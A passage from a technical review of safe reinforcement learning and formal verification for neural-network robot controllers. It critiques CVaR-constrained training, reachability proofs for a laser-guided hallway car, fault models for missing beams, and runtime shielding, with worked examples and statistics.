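If u were 3, three of the ten episodes above would have a cost of at least 3, so u would rise by 0.2β. It stops rising just above 6, where only one episode in ten still reaches it. He and colleagues count new episodes because the critic learns partly from older policies' behaviour and could misjudge the current policy.

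The update of λ is less convincing. It raises λ when u plus the mean cost exceeds the limit of 10 and lowers it when the sum is below the limit. In the example, u is about 6 and the mean is 4, so λ would hardly change, even though the CVaR is 28. He and colleagues argue that u already carries information about the tail, but u marks only where the tail begins. The correct test would replace the mean cost with ten times the average excess over u, which is 22 here. The policy still trains on the critic's tail estimate, but λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, can settle while the CVaR is far above the limit.

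The published results don't show whether this happened, because they include the average cost but not the CVaR. VIA's average cost was 1.52. Since costs can't be negative, the CVaR could be anything from 1.52 to 15.2.

### Carrying a sensor error through the network

The check after training takes a state the robot visited and uses Taylor models to bound the actions the policy could choose if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's error.

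A network with one input and two ReLU units shows how this works. Let the true reading be 0.5, so that the network receives x = 0.5 + 0.01z, with z anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the output be

a = ReLU(2x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The input to the first unit, 0.6 + 0.02z, is always positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged and adds no error. The input to the other unit is 0.01z, which can have either sign, so the output has a kink at z = 0 that no polynomial can match exactly. The straight line 0.0025 + 0.005z comes within 0.0025 of the true output everywhere, so the Taylor model for this unit is that line plus the interval from −0.0025 to 0.0025.

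Subtracting twice this model from the first one gives

a = 0.595 + 0.01z, plus an error between −0.005 and 0.005.

The output must therefore lie between 0.58 and 0.61. The exact range is 0.58 to 0.60, so the bound is slightly too wide but includes every possible output. Plain interval arithmetic, which ignores the relationship between the two units, would give 0.56 to 0.62.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method VIA uses to do this layer by layer, with higher-order polynomials where they help. Marabou gets an exact answer by repeatedly splitting the problem into cases, which this method doesn't do. Its error intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so He and colleagues kept the hidden layers to 26 units. The network's 26 inputs include 20 laser distances, the distance and direction to the goal, the previous action and the remaining budget.

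VIA uses a faster version from *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It fits a polynomial only to units whose input can have either sign, since any other unit outputs either zero or its input. On an underwater robot's controller, this reduced the average computing time from 129 seconds to 6.7 and tightened the bounds. With the original version, errors built up so quickly that almost every starting region looked unsafe.

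Checking one state takes 2.5 seconds on average on He and colleagues' server, and checking a whole run takes 3.8 minutes. A TurtleBot3 at top speed covers 55 cm in 2.5 seconds, so the check is useful for testing a finished policy but too slow to run on the robot while it drives.

The assumed error of 0.01 has little connection to the laser's accuracy. He and colleagues chose it to match the noise that TD3 adds during training, but TD3 adds that noise to actions, not to sensor readings. They don't give a unit. If it is metres, the assumed error is 1 cm, which is too small for the laser on older TurtleBot3 models. ROBOTIS's *LDS-01* lists an error of 1.5 cm below half a metre and 5% beyond that, or 10 cm at 2 m. For the newer laser, ROBOTIS gives 3% between 0.3 m and 6 m, or 6 cm at 2 m. If the network's inputs are scaled, 0.01 could stand for a larger distance.

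A simple way to prepare a policy for sensor noise is to add noise during training. *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which He and colleagues cite for their simulation, added noise to both sensor readings and actions. He and colleagues trained without observation error, so their results don't show how much of their policy's robustness this simpler method would provide.

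### Nine actions, one step ahead

The Taylor model gives a lowest and a highest value for each of the two speeds. He et al. take the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which makes nine combinations, and simulate one control step of the robot's motion under each. A state counts as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine simulations.

The proof covers only the bounds on the action. He and colleagues describe the rest as a sampled robustness test, "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". An action between the nine samples could cause a collision even if none of the nine does. This probably matters little, because in simulation the ranges averaged only 0.019 m/s for forward speed and 0.087 rad/s for turning speed. Over a control step of, say, 0.2 s, two actions that far apart would lead to positions less than 4 mm apart and headings about one degree apart.

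The short horizon is a bigger weakness. Suppose the robot's laser is 0.5 m from a cylinder and the robot is driving straight at it at 0.22 m/s. After 0.2 s the distance is still about 0.46 m, so the state can count as safe, although the robot will cross the collision threshold two steps later if it continues. Ruling this out requires computing a reachable set for the whole vehicle over many steps. Huang and colleagues designed their method to do this by alternating between the network and the equations of motion, but VIA uses only the part that handles the network.

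The proved bounds may also apply to the wrong input. He and colleagues set the remaining budget to its starting value, u, in every check, but the budget changes at every step of a run. In the earlier example, it grew from 6 to 15. Unless the robot also keeps this input fixed while driving, the check covers the actions the policy would choose with a budget it no longer has.

### Six baselines in simulation

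He and colleagues compared VIA with six other methods, all rebuilt on TD3 with the same network size. TD3 and TD7 do not limit cost. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the expected cost, while WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit the CVaR. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent. The safety rate is the share of checked states that counted as safe.

| Method | Success | Collision | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
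| TD3 | 76.7 ± 4.7 | 15.0 ± 7.6 | 98.4 ± 0.8 |
| TD7 | 78.0 ± 7.5 | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 95.1 ± 1.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0 ± 4.9 | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 94.3 ± 2.5 |
| RCPO | 90.0 ± 8.9 | 4.0 ± 4.9 | 97.4 ± 0.3 |
| WCSAC | 88.0 ± 7.5 | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 95.6 ± 1.7 |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0 ± 4.9 | 24.0 ± 4.9 | 94.1 ± 1.5 |
| VIA | 98.3 ± 4.9 | 1.7 ± 4.9 | 99.1 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation reported for VIA's success rate can't be right as described. In the experiments, He and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds, and five success rates that average 98.3%, with none above 100%, can have a standard deviation of at most 3.8 percentage points. The mean is also odd, because each seed was tested on ten pairs of start and goal, so the mean over five seeds should be a multiple of 2%. A rate of 98.3% would fit 59 successes in 60 runs.

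If that is the explanation, VIA had one collision in 60 runs and RCPO had two in 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VIA's advantage over the other five methods is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

CVaR-CPO also limits CVaR but collided in 24% of runs, so limiting CVaR doesn't by itself explain VIA's success. CVaR-CPO was designed to learn only from the current policy's episodes, so moving it to TD3 may have put it at a disadvantage.

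He and colleagues also trained VIA at other levels of α. At α = 0.1, CVaR averages over the worst 90% of episodes and is close to the mean. The collision rate fell from 12.0% at that level to 10.0% at α = 0.5 and 1.7% at α = 0.9. This is the best evidence that focusing on the worst episodes helps. But with the limit fixed at 10, raising α also makes the constraint stricter, so a tighter limit on the mean might have achieved some of the same improvement.

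Other studies find that limiting risk can help a robot complete its task. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, trained a simulated robot with a penalty on CVaR. It reached 448 goals in 100 episodes, compared with 329 with a penalty on the mean cost and 239 with neither penalty, but the average cost of violations was almost the same in all three cases. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based* (2025) describes a four-legged Unitree Go2 that chooses among policies with different risk levels while it operates. Under disturbances, it performed nearly twice as well as a PPO baseline, both on average and in its worst runs. The choice took up to two minutes to settle, which could be a problem where a single bad step does damage.

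### More collisions, same safety rate

He and colleagues then ran VIA on a Clearpath Jackal, a larger wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. Over 500 trials, it succeeded in 90.0 ± 6.3% and collided in 8.0 ± 4.0%, or about 40 trials. They attribute the decline to physical deployment problems, including sensor noise and motor delays. The safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation, which they take as a sign that the policy keeps its verified safety margins in the real world.

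That interpretation is hard to accept because the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%. The safety rate could hardly have reflected this increase. A hundred runs contain about 9,100 states, and the higher rate means about six more collisions. If each extra collision adds one unsafe state just before impact, the safety rate falls by only 0.07 percentage points, far less than its spread of 0.6.

A higher safety rate also doesn't always mean fewer collisions. TD3, trained without any limit on harm, has the second-highest safety rate of the seven methods but the third-highest collision rate. RCPO has a lower safety rate than TD3, even though it collided about a quarter as often. One possible reason is that a crash ends the run, so a run that crashes early contributes few states to the average.

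Even when 99.1% of states are safe, many runs could include an unsafe one. If the states were independent, a run of 91 states would have about a 44% chance (0.991⁹¹) of containing no unsafe state. Unsafe states probably cluster as the robot passes an obstacle, so the share of runs without any is likely higher, but the published average doesn't show how much higher.

He and colleagues argue that the safety rate captures states in which a small sensor error could have caused a collision, while a collision rate counts only actual collisions. Their main example is RCPO, which had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52) but also a lower safety rate in both successful and failed runs. They conclude that average cost can hide a lack of robustness. The difference in cost is weak evidence for this, because both averages have a spread of about 1.5. The differences in safety rate are clearer.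 In runs that ended in a collision, the rate was 94.4 ± 0.2% for VIA and 91.7 ± 0.2% for RCPO.

The check also picks out dangerous runs on the physical robot. Only 0.1% of states were unsafe in successful runs, compared with 9.0% in runs that ended in a collision. Averaging loses most of the useful information in the individual states, so the share of runs with at least one unsafe state would be a better summary. He and colleagues could compute it from the checks they have already done.

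Dong and colleagues had earlier estimated the probability that a robot starting from a random state crashes at some point during a run. They divide the possible starting states into small regions, compute a reachable set for the whole trajectory from each, and weight the failures by how often the robot starts there. This probability is closer to what an operator wants to know, but computing it requires a complete model of the robot and its surroundings. The estimate is also pessimistic because the reachable sets overestimate where the robot can go.

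### Eight cylinders in a hundred square metres

The arena measures 10 by 10 m and contains eight cylinders, four of them in random positions. With one cylinder per 12.5 m², the typical spacing is about 3.5 m. At 0.22 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 1 m/s², a TurtleBot3 stops in about 5 cm. A 5% error in a 1 m reading adds another 5 cm. The usual clearance is many times this 10 cm total, so the arena is confined only where two cylinders happen to stand close together.

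The thresholds would also rule out most confined spaces. A robot that must stay 0.4 m from every obstacle can't pass through a gap narrower than 0.8 m, and it incurs a cost at every step in a gap narrower than 1 m. The episode would end at the entrance to the 0.5 m corridor that the quadruped walked through.

The threshold could be reduced for the smaller TurtleBot3 used in the simulation, whose corners are only about 11 cm from its centre. There is less room to reduce it for the Jackal used in the laboratory, which measures 508 by 430 mm according to Clearpath Robotics. Its corners are 33 cm from its centre, so if the laser sits there, a threshold of 0.4 m leaves only 7 cm between a corner and an obstacle. A laser error of a few centimetres would use up much of that margin, and the Jackal can also drive up to nine times as fast as the smaller TurtleBot3. The Jackal's thinner margin may account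 for some of the additional collisions.

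## A small car in a hallway: proving the whole loop safe, then meeting real laser readings

The check by He and colleagues looked one control step ahead. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) set out to prove a whole seven-second drive safe, with the network, the car's motion and its laser sensor in one calculation. A neural network steers a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway with a right-angle turn. The proof succeeded for 10 of 12 networks. The team then ran all twelve on the physical car. With most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe. In the unmodified hallway only 60% were, and one network with a complete proof crashed in all ten of its runs.

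### A car that steers but cannot brake

The model describes the car by four numbers: its position x and y, its speed v and its heading θ. Ten times a second, the network chooses a steering angle δ between −15° and 15°. The throttle is constant. The rates of change are

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, v̇ = 1.633(2.4 − v), θ̇ = (v/0.45) tan δ,

where 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. The third equation brings the speed to 2.4 m/s. With full steering the car turns on a circle with a radius of 1.68 m, so at top speed a right-angle turn takes at least 1.1 s, or eleven decisions.

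The hallway is 1.5 m wide, which is confined for this car. Even braking at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.1 s, the car would need 0.82 m to stop from top speed, and the wall is only 0.75 m from the middle of the hallway. The network doesn't control the speed, so it can avoid a wall only by steering.

The equations leave out the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre moves, because most verification tools can't handle the inverse tangent in its formula. At full steering this angle would be 7.6°, which would shift the car about 3 cm sideways between decisions. Ivanov and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

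They trained six networks with TD3, the algorithm behind VIA, and six with DDPG, an older algorithm that has one critic instead of two. Neither used a cost budget. The reward was 10 for every step without a crash and −100 for a crash. They also penalized sharp steering outside the turns, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. Half of the networks have two layers of 64 units, with about 5,600 adjustable numbers, and half have two layers of 128, with about 19,500. The Turtlebot policy has 483.

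### What each laser beam should read

The scanner sends out 1,081 beams, but the twelve networks receive only 21 of them, spaced 11.5° apart from 115° on the left to 115° on the right. The longest possible reading is 5 m. Since the walls are flat, the model can calculate every reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d, and the beam makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, then

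reading = d / cos φ.

Suppose the car is in the middle of the hallway and faces straight ahead. The beam 80.5° to the right hits the wall 9.5° from the perpendicular and reads 0.76 m. The beam 11.5° to the right hits it 78.5° from the perpendicular and reads 3.76 m. If the heading is uncertain by 1° either way, the first reading changes by about 2 mm, but the second could be anything from 3.47 m to 4.12 m. A small uncertainty in the heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in the reading of any beam that runs nearly parallel to a wall.

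Near a turn, the model must also compute which wall each beam hits. Suppose the inner corner of a right turn is between 1.0 m and 1.2 m ahead. The beam 34.5° to the right meets the line of the right-hand wall 1.09 m ahead. If the corner is farther than that, the beam hits the wall and the reading is 1.32 m. If the corner is nearer, the beam passes it and crosses the next hallway to the far wall, and the reading is between 3.03 m and 3.14 m.

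### Carrying a set of states around the loop

The verifier, Verisig, starts with a small set of possible states and repeats four steps for each decision:

1. It bounds each of the 21 readings over all the states in the set.
2. It carries those bounds through the network, which gives a range of steering angles.
3. It applies the equations of motion for 0.1 s, which gives a set containing every state the car could reach in that time.
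4. It checks that this set stays clear of the walls, then starts the next round from the states at the end of the 0.1 s.

Covering seven seconds takes 70 rounds, which a program called Flow* calculates using Taylor models. Unlike separate ranges for each quantity, Taylor models can rule out impossible combinations, such as a car that is too far right and steers further right when the network would steer it left.

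Verisig describes the network, like the car, by quantities that change over time, so Flow* can use the same method for both. The network's units apply the function tanh, and tanh(z) is the value at time 1 of a quantity g that starts at zero and changes at the rate z(1 − g²).

The corner example complicates step 1. A single range from 1.32 m to 3.14 m would include many readings that the beam can't return from any of those positions, and the resulting range of steering angles could be too wide to prove anything. The verifier therefore splits the calculation into two branches, one for each wall, and follows both to the end of the drive. Each branch may split again at another beam or a later decision. Ten beams that could each hit either of two walls allow up to 1,024 combinations in one scan, although the geometry rules out many of them.

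Over-estimates also build up, because each round starts from the previous round's enlarged set. If every round widened the set by 5%, it would be 30 times as wide after 70 rounds. A starting range of 20 cm would grow to 6 m, four times the width of the hallway, while a range of 0.5 cm would grow to only 15 cm. Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the 20 cm starting range into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. Narrow slices also cause fewer branches, because a small set of positions is less likely to leave doubt about which wall a beam hits. In the successful 21-beam proofs, the average number of branches was between 1.3 and 3.

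### A margin slightly longer than one decision

The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the next 7 s. Signal temporal logic, a notation that Manganaris and colleagues describe for requirements on quantities that change over time, expresses this as

□[0,7] (distance ≥ 0.3),

where the box means "at every moment in the interval". The notation also gives each run a score for how well it meets the requirement, here its smallest distance minus 0.3 m.

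At top speed the car travels 0.24 m between decisions, so a car heading straight for a wall would use up four fifths of the 0.3 m margin before it could react. Checking the car's position only at each decision could miss this movement, but Flow* also bounds the positions in between. The front axle is 22.5 cm ahead of the centre of mass, so if the model's position refers to that centre, a car facing the wall at the 0.3 m limit has only 7.5 cm between its axle and the wall.

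A car driving parallel to the wall has more time. If it steers towards the wall as sharply as it can, it moves less than 2 cm sideways by the next decision and about 15 cm after three. It needs 0.43 s to cover the full 0.3 m. One bad decision from this position is therefore unlikely to cause a crash, but four or five in a row would.

### Forty beams, almost

Verisig could not finish the proof for two of the twelve networks, even with slices of 0.1 cm and 10 hours of computing. Ivanov and colleagues also trained networks with more beams and put the tool's limit at around 40. Their 41-beam proof covers only 19.6 cm of the 20 cm starting range, because they stopped two of its 100 slices after 24 hours. Verisig also could not handle a larger 41-beam network or either of the 61-beam networks. The complete proofs therefore use 21 beams, about 2% of the scanner's 1,081.

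Each slice took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average for the 21-beam networks. According to the paper, only about 10% of that time went on the neural network, but the published times show 8% to 12% for networks with 64 units per layer and 17% to 20% for those with 128. The sensor and the motion took most of the time, so a faster verifier for the network alone, such as those in the annual competition, would shorten the proofs by at most 20%.

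### Twelve networks in a real hallway

The physical hallway had the same dimensions as the model. The team gave each network ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unaltered.

| Network | Slice size in the proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 2/10 |
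| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | no proof | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | no proof | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
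| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| **Total** | | **109/120** | **72/120** |

(The preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), also titled *Case Study*, lists proofs for only seven of the twelve networks, and gives 9/10 instead of 5/10 for the second large TD3 network in the unmodified hallway.)

In the covered hallway, the two networks without a proof were safe in 19 of 20 runs, and the ten with a proof were safe in 90 of 100. The table therefore doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior when the surfaces are covered. Nearly all the networks drove well there, so the trials couldn't show whether a proof makes a difference. The trials also used a weaker standard than the proof, because a run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, even if it came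 much closer than 0.3 m.

In the unmodified hallway, safety depended more on the training algorithm than on the proof. The TD3 networks were safe in 50 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs thinner slices is more sensitive to its inputs and so less safe on the real car. All the TD3 networks passed with the thickest slices, which fits this idea, but the differences among the DDPG networks do not fit it. The one that passed with 0.5 cm slices was safe in 2 of 10 runs, while the three that needed 0.2 cm slices were safe in 12 of 30.

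### The assumption that failed

Under the theorem, the car stays 0.3 m from the walls if it starts in the given range, moves according to the equations and receives exactly the readings that the formula gives. The condition on the readings did not hold in the physical hallway, because a beam that hits metal or another reflective surface can bounce away, and the scanner then registers nothing in that direction. In the middle of the hallway, the beam 46° to the right should read 1.04 m, but if it bounces away, it reads 5 m, as if there were an opening in the wall.

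The trials give good evidence that the crashes came from this assumption and not from the motion equations or the network. Covering the surfaces reduced crashes from 48 to 11, with the same car, networks and hallway size. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to faulty beams too, since they couldn't eliminate all reflections. They then removed five randomly chosen beams around the turn in simulation and reproduced much of the behavior. Four networks that were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten physical runs were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, respectively.

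Ordinary measurement error also breaks the assumption. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the beams that did not bounce away were within 5 cm of the prediction. But the proof allows no error in any of the 21 readings in each of the 70 scans, a total of 1,470 readings per run. If one reading in a thousand were wrong, independently of the others, only 23% of runs would have every reading right. Most of the other runs could still be safe, because a network can often tolerate a wrong reading, but the theorem would not apply to them.

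The monitor that Mitsch and colleagues use for their rule-based robots could detect many of these faults. For example, a wall 1 m away can't disappear when the car moves 0.24 m between scans. However, readings also jump when a beam passes a corner, so the monitor would need to estimate the car's position to tell a corner from a fault.

### Faults that training could not remove

Once Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the faults in simulation, they tried training with them, varying the starting positions and adding measurement noise. Neither algorithm produced a network that coped with missing beams. They attribute this to the size of the error. With a few centimetres of noise, the wall still appears roughly where it is, but a missing beam makes it look like open space, which is what the network should steer towards near a turn.

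They suggest a recurrent network, which could remember that there was a wall a moment ago. Another possibility is to use the shortest reading in each sector, which would also help the Turtlebot detect chair legs. Each 11.5° sector contains about 46 beams, so the failure of a few would matter little, but using the shortest reading wouldn't help when a metal door makes every beam in a sector fail. The published recordings contain full scans, so anyone could check how often that happened.

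### Any sequence of turns

Seven seconds covers only one turn, so for longer routes Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divide the track into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90° and 120°. For each kind, they prove that a car starting anywhere in a defined entry region reaches a defined exit region without touching a wall. Every exit region lies inside the entry region of any segment that could follow, so the car is safe on a track of any length made from these segments, even if the layout isn't known in advance.

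A straight segment can have any length above a minimum, so its safety proof uses induction. The car may drift out of a narrow band of positions and headings, but after a fixed number of steps it is back in the band and farther down the hallway, so the same argument applies again.

A separate network predicts from the laser readings which kind of segment comes next. It is sometimes wrong when a turn is still far away. The proof covers these mistakes and the wrong steering they cause.

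The 0.1 s between decisions meant that verification needed far more computation. The car can be up to 0.24 m into a new segment before the software detects this, so the team made the entry region 0.25 m longer. That increased the number of slices for each turn from 20 to 1,000. Each slice took between 6 and 12 hours on average, for a total of about 36,500 processor-hours across the four turns. Without the extra length, the total would have been about 210 processor-hours. On the team's 80-core machine, the full calculation would take 19 days if every core were always busy.

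The result applies only to a simulated car with perfect readings. The entry region the team's software found is 8 cm wide and allows less than half a degree of variation in heading. The verified region is only slightly larger, and wheel slip or a faulty beam could easily take a physical car outside it. The safety condition is also weaker than before. It keeps the car's centre 0.15 m from the walls, but the front axle of a car with a 0.45 m wheelbase is 0.225 m ahead of the centre, so a car facing a wall could count as safe with its front axle past the wall's surface.

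### A proof with missing beams

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues replaced the failed assumption with a network that predicts which beams will go missing at each position and heading. They trained it on 115 of the recorded physical runs, and the model sets the beams it predicts will go missing to 5 m. A second network, the denoiser, tries to restore the correct scan and passes it to one of the original steering networks (TD3, 64 units, no. 2). They then used Verisig to prove that the car makes the right-hand turn without crashing from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range.

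This took almost 25,000 processor-hours, compared with about 90 for the original proof for the same steering network. The slices started at 0.025 mm, 200 times thinner than in the original proof. There were 8,236 of them, averaging three hours and about seven branches each. When the verifier can't determine whether the fault model will remove a beam, it has to follow both possibilities, which creates some of the branches.

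The proof covers missing beams only where the fault model predicts them. That model reproduced every beam correctly in 87% of the recorded scans. A larger version reached 100%, but Waite and colleagues verified the smaller one. They had trained several sizes, partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. They used all the recordings for training and kept none for testing. To check the model further, they simulated the original steering networks with the fault model and without the denoiser. For the verified steering network, 92% of simulated runs were safe, close to the 90% on the physical car. For the second large DDPG network, 88% of runs were safe in simulation but only 40% on the car, so the model misses some dangerous faults.

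The fault model is also specific to one hallway. If someone installed a metal cabinet, additional beams would go missing and the proof would no longer apply. Waite and colleagues have not reported trials of the denoiser on the car.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) takes a different approach to the same car, adding uniform random noise to each of the 21 beams. This noise represents ordinary measurement error well, but it poorly represents a wall disappearing from the scan.

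### Probabilities instead of certainty

A proof that allows for faults can also give a probability of failure. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, simulate a car on a coarse grid with eight possible headings. A network estimates the car's state from 21 beams, and a conventional controller steers. The researchers count how often the network gives each answer in each state, rather than verifying the network itself. They use these frequencies to model the whole system as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. A standard program then calculates the chance of crashing or failing to finish a segment in time.

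Since only the frequencies matter, the network can be any size. The calculation for all three kinds of segment (left, right and straight) took six minutes. If the car starts in the centre and faces straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, the worst-case chance of failure is 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns.

These percentages accumulate over a route. If the chance of failure in each segment is at most ε, whatever happened in earlier segments, the chance of at least one failure over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 2%, the bound for ten segments is about 18%. The 2021 proof holds for a route of any length, but it assumes perfect readings.

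The Markov chain also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the car's state is known, but errors caused by reflections are not. Suppose the network misreads a certain state one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of four in a row is 0.01%. If a metal door causes them, the same beams may fail in every scan, and the chance could be close to 10%. A car near a wall can recover from one wrong decision but not four or five, so the model could be far too optimistic about reflections. Watson and colleagues allow separate error frequencies for different conditions, such as bright and dark images in their other example, an aircraft on a taxiway. Separate data for reflective hallways would help, but the model would still treat errors within each condition as independent.

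### Proofs without a time limit

Most of the computation in the hallway proofs goes into following the car through 70 decisions. An invariant, like the braking-distance condition of Mitsch and colleagues, avoids this because the verifier needs to check only that no single step can break it. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) split this check into smaller parts in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. In their case studies, verification that had taken hours or given no answer took seconds. They state that their results hold for an unlimited time.

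*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) describes a related method for a simulated spacecraft. The method uses certificates, which are functions of the state that a network verifier can check, to prove that the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. It replaces a single complicated certificate with a sequence of simpler ones.

An invariant for the hallway car would be hard to find because it would have to account for 21 laser readings that jump at every corner. By comparison, the competition's cersyve problems have at most six inputs. Later studies of the car extended the original proof to longer routes, missing beams and probabilities of failure, but all of those up to 2025 still use 21 beams.

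## Overriding unsafe actions only where the network can fail

The hallway proofs help only with networks that pass, and most trained networks fail much simpler checks, as 778 of the 780 Turtlebot policies did. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to keep using a network that fails. While the robot runs, a component called a shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a specification. In tests, running the shield at every step prevented every collision, but the robot's decisions took 31 to 40 times as long to compute. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore used a verifier to prove where the network is safe and ran the shield only on the remaining inputs, which cut the computing time by 41% to 65%.

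### Building a shield by elimination

A shield needs a specification and a model. For a mobile robot, the specification could be the linear temporal logic formula □¬collision, which means "no collision at any step". This notation resembles the one used for the hallway car, but it uses steps instead of seconds. The model lists the states that could come next for each state and action.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game between the robot, which chooses the actions, and its surroundings, which determine what happens next. The robot wins if it never enters a forbidden state. The shield has to keep it among the states from which it can always win. Goodall and colleagues find these states by elimination:

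1. Remove every state that breaks the specification.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

The remaining states form a control-invariant set, meaning that from each of them at least one action is certain to keep the robot inside the set. The shield permits only such actions, so it treats an action with even a 1% chance of leaving the set as unsafe.

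Some specifications depend on what the robot did earlier. For example, one of the Turtlebot properties forbids turning left twelve times in a row, but the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has just turned left. A monitor therefore counts consecutive left turns from 0 to 11 and has one more state for a violation. Pairing every robot state with every monitor state turns the rule into a list of forbidden states, and the elimination works as before with thirteen times as many states.

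### One step ahead in a dead-end corridor

Suppose a robot must drive forward one cell at every step, like the hallway car with its fixed throttle. It reaches a junction where one branch is a wide loop that it can drive around forever and the other is a dead end, three cells long and too narrow to turn around in.

A shield that looks only one step ahead lets the robot enter the dead end because the end wall is still several steps away. It lets the robot move into the second and third cells for the same reason. In the third cell, the only action drives the robot into the wall, so the shield has no safe action to substitute.

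Elimination detects this trap before the robot enters it. Step 1 removes the collision state, and the rounds of step 2 remove the third cell, then the second and the first. The junction stays in the set because the robot can still take the loop from there. The shield therefore blocks the turn into the dead end, four steps before the crash. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

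If the robot can stop, all three cells stay in the set, because standing still in a dead end never causes a collision. The specification rules out bad events but doesn't require the robot to reach a destination. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that unless the specification is tight, trivial actions such as standing still at an urban intersection may be the only ones a program can verify as safe.

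### Five policies with clean records

Most of Corsi and colleagues' evidence comes from Particle World, a simulated arena in which a robot moves towards a target. The network receives eight numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, and the positions of the robot and the target. It has two layers of 16 units and one output for each direction. The robot moves in the direction with the highest output, by 0.055 times that output. An output of 0.8 therefore means a step of 0.044 units, which is safe if the measured distance in that direction is at least 0.044.

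The specification requires that the robot never take a step longer than the measured distance in that direction. This covers only one step ahead, but that should be enough here because the robot has no momentum and can always take a shorter step, so it can't trap itself as in the corridor.

The researchers trained more than 250 policies and picked the five best, which reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. For each policy, Marabou, the verifier from the Turtlebot study, still found inputs on which it would drive into an obstacle.

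Another test measured collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without the shield and zero with it. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentages of runs or of steps, but percentages of runs fit the collision-free trials much better. In that case, the chance that all five policies would complete 100 runs each without a collision is about 16%. If they are percentages of steps and a typical run lasts 20 steps, about 35 of those 500 runs should have ended in a collision.

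The shield overrode between 5% and 11% of actions, far more than the collision rates would suggest. One possible reason is that a collision ends an unshielded robot's run, whereas a shielded robot survives and may attempt the same move again at the next step. If so, some shielded robots may spend a long time trying to move into a wall without reaching the target. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the shield doesn't necessarily choose the best safe action, but they don't report success rates with it on.

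### How many clean trials are enough

A policy that collides with probability p in each run completes n independent runs without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
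| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A hundred clean trials are therefore weak evidence against a collision rate of 0.2% or 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or three weeks of continuous driving if each physical run takes one minute. A single collision raises the total to about 47,000 trials, and retraining the network restarts the count.

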